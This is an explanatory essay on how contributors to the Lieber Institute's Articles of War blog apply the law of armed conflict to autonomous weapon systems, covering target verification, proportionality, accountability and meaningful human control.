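# Autonomous weapons on Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's law-of-war blog

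## The blog, its contributors and the law they apply

The Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, launched Articles of War in August 2020 as a blog about the law of armed conflict. Military lawyers and legal scholars have since used it to debate autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. They apply international humanitarian law (IHL), the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict, which US military lawyers call the law of armed conflict (LOAC). The drafters of this law mostly assumed that a person would pick each target, and contributors disagree about how much the rules depend on that assumption.

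The Lieber Institute dates from 2016. It is named after Francis Lieber, the main drafter of the code of conduct that the Union army issued to its soldiers in 1863, and it traces the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions back to that code. In their launch post, *Welcome to Articles of War* (2020), the blog's editors said they planned to publish about one post a week, on subjects from detention to emerging technology. *Welcome to the Blogosphere, Articles of War!* (2020), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, gave the number of authors as seven, all well known in the field.

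The list is much longer now, and the posts are still short. On the blog's *Submissions* page, the editors ask for 800 to 2,000 words and tell writers to open with their conclusion. A post is therefore closer to a specialist's opinion piece than to a law-review article. Some posts condense longer papers the author has published elsewhere.

Posts carry a standing disclaimer that the views are the author's own and do not necessarily reflect the official position of the Academy, the Army or the Department of Defense. The blog does not screen articles "to fit a particular editorial agenda" or endorse what it publishes. Recent posts add that authorship does not indicate affiliation with the blog, the Institute or West Point. This applies to serving officers too. The profile of Colonel Andrew McKee, an Army lawyer, is labeled "Guest Author" and carries the same notice as a civilian researcher's.

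On the submissions page, the editors reserve the right to reject a piece that falls outside the publication's "editorial line". They probably mean subject, accuracy and style rather than opinion, since they have published both a call for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons and a serving officer's argument that no such treaty is needed. But they also say that they emphasise "military operational perspectives", and a pool of authors that includes many military lawyers may lean one way without anyone screening for it. A view that recurs on the blog belongs to the named authors who express it, not to the Institute or the US Army.

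The Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a separate project, will come closer to a collective statement. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead it, with Klaudia Klonowska as managing director. Drafting began in January 2025, and the project should run into 2027. The manual is intended for commanders and their legal advisers. Partners include the US Naval War College, the Netherlands Defence Academy and the National University of Singapore, whose Centre for International Law lists autonomous systems and decision-support tools within the manual's scope. Such manuals set out how experts interpret the law and do not bind states.

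### What the blog has published on autonomous weapons

Autonomy came up in the blog's first months, but a UN report on Libya gave the subject a concrete case. On 8 March 2021 a UN panel of experts described an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces allied to the Government of National Accord drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops, in a passage reproduced in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. News coverage focused on whether a robot had killed a human for the first time.

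Hitoshi Nasu, then a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, thought this was the wrong question. In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he pointed out that the panel had not said for certain that anyone died in an unsupervised attack, and asked instead whether such a drone could comply with the law and whether its users had employed it lawfully. *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021), published three months later by Lauren Sanders and Damian Copeland, research fellows at the University of Queensland, started from the same incident. It asked what standard of performance a machine must meet before a state may field it, and who answers for it afterwards.

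In November 2022 the blog broadened its coverage with a *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), which grew out of an expert workshop that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy organised. Its six authors wrote about military AI in general and how states' policies on "responsible AI" relate to international law, with posts on biased data, command responsibility and the legal review of weapons. Over the next two years the war in Gaza drew attention to targeting software, and the blog's *Emerging Technologies* index lists several posts on the Israeli systems known as Gospel and Lavender.

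The November 2025 series came out of a symposium that the Institute co-hosted that May with lawyers from Army Futures Command and the Strauss Center at the University of Texas. Participants worked through scenarios set in 2040. Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, who teaches law at West Point, introduced the *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025), and three posts followed. Charles Trumbull, a State Department lawyer until 2024 who now teaches at the University of South Carolina, wrote *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Major Bryan Jack, who advises an Army headquarters on national security law, argued in *The Law and LAWS* (2025) that existing law is enough. Colclough and McKee, the senior lawyer for US Army forces in Europe and Africa, wrote *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (2025), which covers weapons that soldiers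 modify in the field.

The longest treatment so far is a ten-post series by a writer from outside the military, Gerald Mako, a research affiliate of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum. It ran from March to September 2026, beginning with *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Further posts covered China, Russia, the United States and Europe. The sixth, *Compliance by Design I* (2026), began a five-part study of how arms manufacturers and software firms in the United States, China, Europe and Israel build legal requirements into their products. In late August, the blog also published a post by Aurel Sari, professor of public international law at Exeter, on the duty to verify targets.

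### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

Trumbull notes that no definition of an AWS is generally accepted, but most writers on the blog use something like the one above. The difficult word in it is "select". A person normally still chooses the kind of target, such as enemy tanks, and the area to search. The machine then compares what its sensors detect (heat, sound, radio signals, shape) with a target profile and attacks an object that matches. The operator often does not know in advance which tank the weapon will hit, or where or when.

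Strikes on an air-defence radar can illustrate how an AWS differs from similar systems. If an officer finds the radar on a satellite image and programs its coordinates into a cruise missile, the missile may steer itself for hundreds of kilometres, but it is not an AWS on the working definition because a person chose the target. If software sifts intercepted signals and suggests the radar to the officer, who approves or rejects the strike, the software is a decision-support system. Such software may propose a person or an object as a target, but a human operator by definition keeps the final decision, as Renato Wolf writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. Gospel and Lavender are also decision-support systems, at least as press reports describe them.

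Finally, suppose the officer launches a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it detects something to strike. If it dives on a radar that its own sensor has found, and nobody has approved that particular attack, it is an AWS.

Contributors to the blog do not all use the term "autonomous weapon" in the same way. Mako counts torpedoes and cruise missiles among the older autonomous weapons because they strike without real-time human input, and adds that some loitering munitions are hard to classify as either supervised or fully autonomous. An AWS does not need modern AI. Jack points to mines, which the Pentagon's law-of-war manual treats as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) starts with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy built to detect and engage airborne threats. Guns of that type have been in service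 since the early 1980s, and more than twenty other states have adopted the Phalanx.

### The rules, applied to one munition

Most of the rules that the blog's contributors argue over are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The earlier example of the loitering munition illustrates what these rules require. A commander sends it over a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for up to six hours, with a seeker tuned to the signals of one type of air-defence radar.

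**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, treats Article 48 of the Protocol as the basic rule. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An air-defence radar is military by its nature and will almost always meet this test. A civilian airport's radar becomes a lawful target only if the enemy uses it, or intends to use it, for military action, and it may stop being one while the munition is still in the air. If the munition's seeker cannot tell the two kinds of radar apart, the commander has a problem with distinction even before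 considering casualties.

**Proportionality** bans attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Hitting a radar in an empty field may put no civilians at risk, but hitting the same radar beside a block of flats could endanger the residents. The commander must judge this at launch, for every place in the box where the munition might find a radar. As Trumbull stresses, the law requires a reasonable, good-faith assessment based on the information the attacker has or should have, not certainty, and a civilian death does not by itself prove a violation.

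**Precautions** are the practical steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. One is target verification, which means doing everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. They must also choose weapons and methods to limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. For the munition, this could mean checking the box for civilian radars beforehand, shrinking it, cutting the six hours to one, fitting a smaller warhead or keeping a radio link through which an operator can abort. Article 57 places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. But part of the checking now happens inside the munition after launch, and Sari's paper is about what the duty of verification requires in that case.

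Under the **Martens Clause**, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific treaty rule applies. The munition could satisfy every rule above and kill the radar's crew, all of them lawful targets, without any human having known they were there. Some lawyers hold that this would still violate the clause. Mako uses the clause to argue for meaningful human control, a proposed standard under which people would keep real judgment over the selection and attack of targets. Both the force of the clause and what the standard would require in practice are disputed. A 2026 post in the blog's *Topics* index is titled "The Martens Clause: International Law's Favourite Rule That Nobody Uses".

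**Article 36** applies earlier than the other rules. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Before the munition reached any unit, lawyers would ask whether it can be aimed specifically at military radars or will strike anything that transmits. How they find out, and what happens when the software later changes, are separate questions.

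Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to Additional Protocol I. This matters because the blog's contributors write so much about American practice, and because some of the best-known loitering munitions, the Harpy and the Harop, are Israeli. Customary law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as obligatory, still binds both states. Trumbull notes that it includes distinction and proportionality. According to McKee and Colclough, Article 36 is generally not part of customary law, but they think that other commitments under the law of war imply some duty to review weapons. The US practice of reviewing weapons is older than the Protocol.

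### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed new rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The UN calls the weapons under discussion "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all the treaty's parties, has met in Geneva since 2017 to discuss them. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Sanders and Copeland record that its members have agreed that IHL applies fully to these weapons, but Jack points out that after more than a decade of talks states have not settled what "human control" means. The "rolling text" is the chair's successive draft of elements for a possible agreement. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) appeared days before the final session opened on 31 August 2026, with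 the chair's June draft under consideration and a review conference of the whole treaty due in November. According to one post in the blog's index, the group's final report does little more than restate existing IHL.

For now, an army that fields the radar-hunting munition does so under the rules above. The contributors disagree about whether those rules are sufficient. Jack considers them adequate as they stand, and Nasu argued in 2021 that they already prohibit any system that cannot comply. Sanders and Copeland would keep the same rules but have each state work out what standard of performance satisfies them for every function it hands to a machine. Mako wants a binding instrument that prohibits fully autonomous weapons.

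## The case that existing targeting law can govern autonomous weapons

For existing law to govern the radar-hunting munition, someone or something must make the checks that Article 57 requires. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) separates the checks a commander can finish before launch from those only the weapon can make. He concludes that the weapon carries out part of the duty to verify a target, and that existing law allows this. His August post for Articles of War summarizes this argument.

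He first describes how armies choose targets without autonomous weapons. Under NATO doctrine, staff officers find candidates, build a folder of intelligence on each, test that intelligence and validate the target, which includes deciding that it is a lawful military objective. Because weeks may pass before anyone attacks the target, the doctrine adds a last step, positive identification, in which the people about to fire check that the object in front of them is the one in the folder.

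### Four parts of verification

Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and Sari divides this verification into four steps. Attackers gather information about a possible target and assess how reliable that information is. They characterise the target in law by deciding whether it is a military objective. They also individuate it, confirming that the object they are about to strike is the one they examined in the other steps.

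Sari's argument depends mostly on individuation, the requirement that attackers identify the particular target as well as its category. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not tell a crew whether the vehicle on their screen is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari finds this requirement in several sources. The ICRC's draft rules of 1958 required attackers to make sure that a target belonged to a military category and that they had "duly identified" it. Norway's military manual refers to locating "the right person". In the war-crimes case against Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges did not accept that the character of an area made attacks in it lawful, and looked at who the victims were in each incident.

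People can complete all four parts before firing if a person has already picked the target, but not with an AWS, because at activation there is no particular object to confirm. The commander can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, build a profile of them and set how close a match must be. But no one can confirm that a given emitter is one of those radars until the weapon finds it, and by then no human is taking part. If a human made that check, the human would have chosen the target and the weapon would no longer count as an AWS.

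### Two weapons

Sari works through two Israeli weapons to show how the parts divide.

| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Humans supply a library of hostile radar signatures; the weapon searches its area for emissions | Humans supply target profiles; the weapon searches with an electro-optical sensor |
| Assessing reliability | Humans set the confidence a match must reach; the weapon compares each emission with the library | Humans set the confidence; the weapon compares each object with learned visual features |
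| Legal characterisation | Humans, before launch | Humans, before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon | The weapon, which also tracks the object until it strikes |

Operators can launch the Harpy without knowing where any radar is, and it breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. Sari considers the machine's share of the targeting decision modest, because the signal it detects is the same feature that puts the radar in the target category, and because it strikes as soon as it finds a match, which leaves little time for circumstances to change. This reasoning seems right for identifying the radar, but not for judging what surrounds it.

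Before a strike, the software in Rafael's SPICE-250 guided bomb learns what a type of target looks like. The learned features are proxies for the facts that make something a military objective, and a bomb that relies on them can only be as accurate as they are. The weapon must also track the right object from detection to impact. Sari adds that if the system adjusted its own profiles or thresholds, it would be hard to say whether it was still applying the humans' legal category or making a new one.

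In his post Sari calls both weapons fielded systems, but the SPICE-250 example is partly hypothetical. According to the working paper, in standard use the pilot picks a target type and allocates a target to each bomb, so the bomb is not an AWS on the working definition. When Rafael announced the feature in 2019, automatic selection of a second target was only a possible upgrade. Sari asks readers to assume a version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides its attack among them.

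### The Red Cross's objection

The ICRC set out a contrary view in a 2026 position paper, which Sari reports in detail. It holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". In the ICRC's view, machines may do technical work, but whether something is a military objective depends on context and values that a generalised target profile cannot capture.

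Since nobody intervenes after activation, a person has to make the judgment beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. That person must be satisfied that anything it hits while active, anywhere in its area, will be a lawful target, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. The commander of the radar-hunting munition would have to be satisfied of this for every radar it might match across 100 square kilometres for six hours. Few commanders could be, so the ICRC wants strict limits on target types, area, duration and situations of use. It would ban any AWS whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and any designed or used to attack people.

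One of Sari's three objections is that technical and legal work do not separate as neatly as the ICRC's argument requires. A sensor that collects data and matches it to a required level of confidence is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and Article 57 requires both. The ICRC could reply that a breathalyser measures alcohol, but a court still decides whether the driver broke the law. With an AWS, however, no court reviews the reading before the weapon strikes.

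He also objects that at activation there is no particular object to judge, only a category.

His remaining objection is probably the most damaging, because it relies on the ICRC's own commitments. The same position paper endorses the view that attackers may not classify objects as military in advance, since this would negate their duty to keep validating the target. It says they must gather and analyse information up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it, and that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions. If the attack begins at activation, it includes the munition's whole flight, so checking must continue during that flight, when only the machine is there to do it.

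### What the argument proves

If Sari's analysis of verification is right, either the law lets a machine individuate the target, or no weapon that picks its own targets can ever comply. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept the second possibility, because they believe the law requires attackers to exercise a discretion that automated systems lack. They could agree with everything Sari writes about the four parts and treat it as further proof that AWS are unlawful, so the analysis does not by itself show that delegation is lawful.

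Sari has two other arguments that delegation is lawful. First, Article 57 specifies who owes the duty but not what instruments they may use to carry it out. Second, neither the ICRC nor most states regard every AWS as unlawful. The June draft in Geneva would prohibit some and regulate the rest, which would make no sense if all of them were already illegal. A negotiating draft is decent evidence of what states believe but weak evidence of what a 1977 treaty means. The lack of a rule on instruments in Article 57 is not strong support either. Copeland has argued that some of the Protocol's rules were clearly written with human cognition in mind, and a critic might point to the rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Sari answers that this rule only prescribes what must happen when the information is insufficient. He may well be right, but his case for lawful delegation depends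 on these points of interpretation, which are more contestable than his account of verification.

A defender of the ICRC could also try to use the words "everything feasible" to escape the dilemma. The duty to verify requires effort but does not require attackers to guarantee a result. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, states rejected a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified a military objective, a requirement Britain thought unrealistic. Precautions are feasible if they are practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. On this reading, a commander who checks everything possible before activation has met the duty. A human check after activation is not feasible, so omitting it does not breach the law, and no machine has made a legal judgment.

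This helps the ICRC less than it appears to. The later check is impossible only because the commander chose a weapon that rules it out. If a drone with a video link was available and could have done the job, a human check was feasible. Feasibility also limits how hard attackers must try and how sure they must be, but they must still verify the particular objective.

The reply works best for narrow missions. If the commander knows that no civilian radar in the box resembles the target signature, and cuts the six hours to twenty minutes, she can say, without having seen it, that any radar the munition hits will be military. Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues argue that current law already lets combatants rely on complex weapons, including AWS, if they can do so consistently with their obligations, and that much then depends on how confident they are in the weapon's behaviour. But the commander's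 confidence depends partly on the seeker matching signatures correctly, so the machine still makes the check, even though the ICRC's defender no longer describes it as a legal check.

On wider missions, the two views differ when a commander cannot vouch in advance for everything the weapon might match. The ICRC's position is that she should tighten the limits or not launch. Sari's position would let her launch if the weapon could reliably make the remaining checks itself.

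States also disagree about how certain it must be that a target is lawful before an attack. Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks looking for one fixed threshold is misguided, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk that a mistake would pose. That view is awkward for his own position, because the confidence level an operator loads before launch is a fixed threshold unless someone programs it to vary.

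### Why proportionality is harder

Other duties besides verification also continue after activation. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the civilian harm from a strike against its military advantage without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it. An attacker also needs this knowledge to meet the duty to choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least. Sari sees three ways to design a weapon that meets these obligations.

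- **Return control to a human.** The weapon sends what its sensors have detected to an operator, who makes the assessment before it strikes. This slows the attack and gives up much of the reason for using an AWS.
- **Delegate the assessment to the machine.** This keeps the speed, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that current systems are not sophisticated enough for proportionality.
- **Disengage.** The weapon breaks off whenever a strike would call for a judgment it cannot make. This demands the least of the technology, but the weapon must break off for a parked car or a farm shed as well as for people, because the rule also protects civilian objects. Over inhabited ground it might rarely strike at all.

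To disengage, a weapon must detect whatever should make it stop. The Harpy's radar seeker, for example, would not detect a family in the next building.

Proportionality is the hardest case because better sensors would not settle it. Sensors can help establish whether an emitter is a hostile radar, but deciding whether damage to ten homes is "excessive" requires weighing civilian harm against military gain, and the two have no common unit. The gain also depends on the rest of the battle, since destroying a radar may matter a great deal if aircraft are due to pass within the hour but very little if their raid has been cancelled.

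Sari goes further and argues that the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has selected its target. This seems too strong. The rule concerns expected harm, and a commander who sends a munition over empty desert can reasonably predict the harm from striking any target there without knowing which one it will hit. Several other contributors to the blog rely on such judgments.

### Limits set before launch

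Camilla Cooper, who teaches operational law at the Norwegian Defence University College, would build existing military controls into the weapon. In *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022), she starts from the lists of what soldiers may and may not attack, and adds limits of time and place. A bridge might be a lawful target only while enemy forces are likely to cross it, so the authority to attack it should expire. Rules of engagement could restrict attacks on people to those actively attacking friendly forces. She thinks autonomous weapons with such restrictions could lawfully be used even against people, a use the ICRC would prohibit.

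On proportionality, Cooper holds that a computer cannot replace the commander's judgment of what an attack is worth or when harm becomes excessive. She would have the weapon attack only where the expected collateral damage is zero or very low, and cancel if unidentified people appear within its effects radius. This resembles Sari's option of disengaging. Allowing even very low damage still requires a human to decide that some harm is acceptable before anyone knows which target the weapon will find. Sari doubts that anyone can complete that judgment so early.

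In his Articles of War post, Trumbull uses a hypothetical drone to show how much limits set in advance can reduce the risk to civilians. In tests, the drone recognises enemy armoured vehicles 99 percent of the time, but it mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If those errors are independent, a drone that encounters seven buses before it finds an armoured vehicle will more likely than not attack a bus. The danger therefore depends on where and when the commander uses it. Trumbull would launch it at night, keep it 500 feet from schools and fit a smaller munition where civilians may be near. Launching at night protects the children more than the buses, and even an empty bus is a civilian object, so the exclusion zones have to prevent most of the mistaken strikes.

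Trumbull agrees with the ICRC that legal obligations cannot pass to machines, but he also describes verification as one of the functions that an autonomous weapon system takes over. He appears to separate owing a duty from doing the work that fulfils it, and Sari, who insists that the law binds humans, does much the same. Trumbull treats the machine's error rate as a source of uncertainty that the commander must manage, whereas Sari treats the machine's check as part of the verification that the law requires. Sari would let operators delegate the task only if they can anticipate how the system will perform it and account afterwards for how it did.

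Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, focuses on whether to use the weapon at all. A reflection from a stained-glass window might defeat an otherwise reliable AWS, and no test can cover every such input. In *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), a summary of his book, he proposes that programmers, reviewers and commanders agree on an "Intended Operational Environment", such as low- to medium-density towns and suburbs, in daytime, against regular forces and without extreme weather. Commanders can rely on the reviewers' legal assessment as long as they stay within that environment. A flowchart based on Articles 51 and 57 then takes them through the remaining questions, and some branches end in an instruction not to use the weapon. Sari credits Kwik's book with recognising that some duties arise only after activation, but not with following through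 the implications. Commanders do work through the flowchart before ordering the attack, so it cannot cover what the weapon detects later.

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, thinks the war in Ukraine has largely ended human approval of each strike. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he cites a Ukrainian commander's description of a drone-saturated zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. Jamming there routinely cuts the operator's link, which is also a serious problem for Sari's option of returning control to a human. Carey would instead have humans exercise judgment by choosing the weapon's program and mapping the battlefield. Commanders would divide the map into cells, rate the risk in each and cap the autonomy allowed there for a set time. The drone would carry the map and a clock, and would switch to its most restrictive mode when that time ran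 out.

Carey is more willing to delegate than the others in one respect, since he would let a machine with a high enough rating make targeting decisions by itself even in a cell that contains a hospital. But a cell's rating is a judgment about an area, and the judges in the Milošević case would not let an area's character decide whether attacks in it were lawful. Carey acknowledges that keeping the ratings accurate as the battle moves is "the real work". If a family returns to a farmhouse an hour into a two-hour window, a drone without a communications link would still have a map showing the cell as empty, and only its own sensors could reveal the mistake.

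## The case for new rules, and the accountability gap

If Carey's drone kills the family that returned to the farmhouse, an investigator will look for a person or a state to hold responsible. Mako argues that under current law there may be neither, which he calls the accountability gap. His March 2026 post examines criminal prosecution, command responsibility, state responsibility and civil claims, and finds problems with all of them, though some are more serious than others.

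### Four routes to responsibility

A prosecutor must prove a guilty mind as well as a criminal act to convict anyone of a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent or knowledge" by default. Mako expects programmers to argue that they could not have foreseen a particular failure in combat, since even the developers of a deep-learning system do not fully understand how it works. In *Holding Autonomy to Account*, Sanders and Copeland describe a commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it cannot recognise signs of civilian status, such as clothing, age and activity, where it will operate. They ask whether the resulting deaths could amount to the war crime of wilful killing, and leave the question open.

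Trumbull's hypothetical drone, which mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, shows why the answer is hard. Under the Statute, people know of a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowing that it might occur is not enough. A commander who expects the drone to meet one bus accepts a 10 percent chance of hitting it. If the errors are independent, the drone would have to meet 44 buses for the chance of hitting at least one to reach 99 percent. A prosecutor might have a case if the commander expected 44 buses, but would have a weak one if the commander expected only one. So Mako has a point, because a commander can knowingly take a large risk with civilian lives and still fall short of the default standard. But this commander knew the error rate exactly, so the difficulty does not come from a "black box".

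Mako's argument is weaker on state responsibility. He thinks lawyers will struggle to attribute to a state a weapon's unpredictable actions that nobody specifically directed. But an army is an organ of the state, and its soldiers launched the weapon. Unpredictability can make a violation harder to prove, but the weapon's actions are still attributable to the state. Sanders and Copeland cite Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and an older Hague rule, under which a state may have to pay compensation for violations. They also mention a fact-finding commission under Article 90, which could ask what the state's own legal review had found, though states have rarely considered using it. The main problem is enforcement, which is just as weak for violations committed with artillery.

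Victims who sue for compensation often face state immunity, which generally shields a state from claims in another country's courts. If a case proceeds, the weapon's architecture and training data may be classified. Suing the manufacturer is not obviously easier. Sanders and Copeland report that lawyers have not settled whether negligence or product liability law applies in armed conflict, and that in recent cases on self-driving cars, responsibility has generally fallen on the human controller rather than the designer. Immunity and secrecy also hinder claims over conventional weapons, but with an AWS, the evidence of why it fired may exist only in software that the defendant holds.

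All of these routes presuppose that someone broke the law, but many mistaken strikes break no law. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, makes this point in *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, which he wrote after a CCW meeting in December 2021 failed to produce a protocol. Since proportionality depends on expected harm, he thinks an attack with an AWS satisfies both distinction and proportionality unless someone programs or uses the weapon to attack civilians deliberately, or launches it knowing that the expected harm is excessive. Cox seems right that people who object to the outcome itself need a different concept of accountability, but his test omits precautions. A commander who could have checked the route for school buses and did not bother has breached a duty, even if she meant no harm to civilians.

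In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, legal scholar Marta Bo (2025) disputes the claim that, with or without AI, there will always be gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes. This complicates Mako's case for a ban. If the law already fails to punish careless human targeting, that failure is not a special reason to prohibit autonomous weapons, and if lawmakers can fix it, they may not need a ban.

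### Command responsibility

Mako writes that command responsibility "fails when applied to AWS" because it presupposes effective control over human subordinates. Later in the post, he calls it a key accountability mechanism that can help close the gap without new treaties. He ends by asking states for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons.

The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It therefore applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A munition has no intentions and commits no crimes, so Mako's first statement is correct about the doctrine as it stands. When he restates the doctrine, he replaces the subordinate with "a system under their control". That would be a new rule, and a useful one, because a "should have known" standard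 covers careless commanders whom an "intent or knowledge" standard does not. But judges could adopt it only by analogy, and the Rome Statute prohibits extending the definition of a crime by analogy.

Carey describes the situation more simply, as a commander using a weapon. On that view, the officer who launches the radar-hunting munition is the attacker, not the munition's supervisor, and the ordinary rules for attackers apply to her. Command responsibility still applies one level up, so a general who should have known that his officers were launching munitions that could not tell military radars from civilian ones may be liable without any new treaty. However, the prosecutor must first show that one of those officers committed a crime, which brings back the problem of knowledge.

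Perhaps Mako means command responsibility as a fallback, since he rates the chance of a binding instrument as "slim to none". That would remove the contradiction, but if the fallback works, accountability is no longer much of a reason for the ban, and he has to rely on his other grounds, such as his doubt that a machine can judge proportionality. If it does not work, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would still leave an accountability gap for partly autonomous ones, where he also finds responsibility hard to assign. A treaty that made it a crime to use an AWS recklessly would address the problem he describes better than a ban does. He comes close to this when he suggests wider doctrines of superior responsibility for the ICC.

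His other proposals are more modest. Engineers would build in logs or use models that people can interpret, so that a court could judge whether the harm was foreseeable. Programmers, manufacturers and commanders would share liability according to the risks each controls, much as in product liability law. An international body would monitor compliance, and legal reviews of new weapons would be mandatory.

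### Swarms and missing decisions

Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, disagrees that the law has a gap. In *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), he argues that engineers are designing systems without the human decision the law depends on. A drone swarm needs a rule for combining many machines' readings into one action, and people settle that rule long before the swarm flies. He describes three such arrangements in Ukraine.

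- In small teams, each drone engages only when it meets its own targeting threshold. Ukrainian units worked roughly this way early in the war, and explicit human confirmations left a record.
- In a large distributed operation, the attack succeeds if enough drones get through. Oktenli thinks responsibility then spreads across the whole group, and that no single drone's conduct reveals whether the operation respected the law.
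- In a group with a lead drone, as analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes, the decision is easy to locate. But an enemy who deceives the leader misleads every follower.

His opening example fits none of these well. In Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, Ukraine sent roughly 100 drones against Russian airbases, and a separate pilot reportedly flew each one. He also makes too much of the distributed case. The law applies to each strike, so a drone that hits a school bus has hit a civilian object, however well the other drones performed. But an investigator may not find anyone who chose that target.

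Oktenli wants lawyers to examine the combining rule before deployment and to identify where a human exercises judgment in each mode of operation. This is sensible, but the law may still need additions. He himself cites Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, who counts unsettled law among the reasons accountability is difficult, along with unpredictable software, the number of people involved and conduct that a commander cannot foresee. Sanders and Copeland also point to the number of people involved. Those who design, train, test and deploy an AWS may not know how others will use their work, and several small failures may add up to one unlawful strike.

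Carey's maps partly address this. They record which officer set each boundary, so investigators would know whom to question about the farmhouse, and could ask whether that officer classified the area correctly and whether the drone should have been certified. But an officer who misjudges an area in good faith probably commits no offence under present law.

Like Mako, Oktenli wants tamper-proof records of when sensors disagreed and what probability the system assigned to each determination. But a log can only record what the system perceived. If an enemy gradually distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks, the records will look consistent but be wrong. Oktenli would therefore make the integrity of incoming data a separate obligation. Two 2026 posts titled *Hollow Control* describe the same danger for human operators, who can make the right decision based on false information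 and remain in command in name only.

### Human control as a remedy

The danger matters because Mako's main remedy is meaningful human control. He would require either points at which a human can veto an attack or clear limits on how a weapon operates, with higher confidence thresholds in complex settings. He concedes that the war in Gaza exposed the limits of this remedy. He writes that Israeli operators reportedly approved AI-generated targets in about 20 seconds each, "leading to a 10% error rate" and thousands of civilian deaths.

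Both figures come from an investigation that the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024, based on interviews with intelligence officers. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The 10 percent came from a manual check of a sample of Lavender's output, and measured how often the software was wrong about a person's links to armed groups. The errors therefore came from the software and not, as Mako's wording implies, from hurried approval, though hurried approval would have let them through. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. Lavender is a decision-support system, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate an AWS would be and better evidence that human approval can be close to worthless.

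Carey makes the same complaint about operators approving targets in seconds, which he calls laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature. *Algorithmic Friction and the Illusion of Positive Control*, another 2026 post in the blog's index, argues that an approval records a commander's authorization of an action but does not by itself establish that the commander understood the recommendation.

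Masoud Zamani, who teaches international law at the University of British Columbia, doubts that anyone has defined "meaningful human control" well enough to enforce it. In *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), he traces the phrase to a 2013 policy paper on British unmanned systems, which used it in two ways. The paper asked the government to commit to human control over individual attacks, and it also used the absence of such control to identify the weapons Britain should never develop. One of the paper's contributors later said the phrase meant a set of processes and rules rather than physical control.

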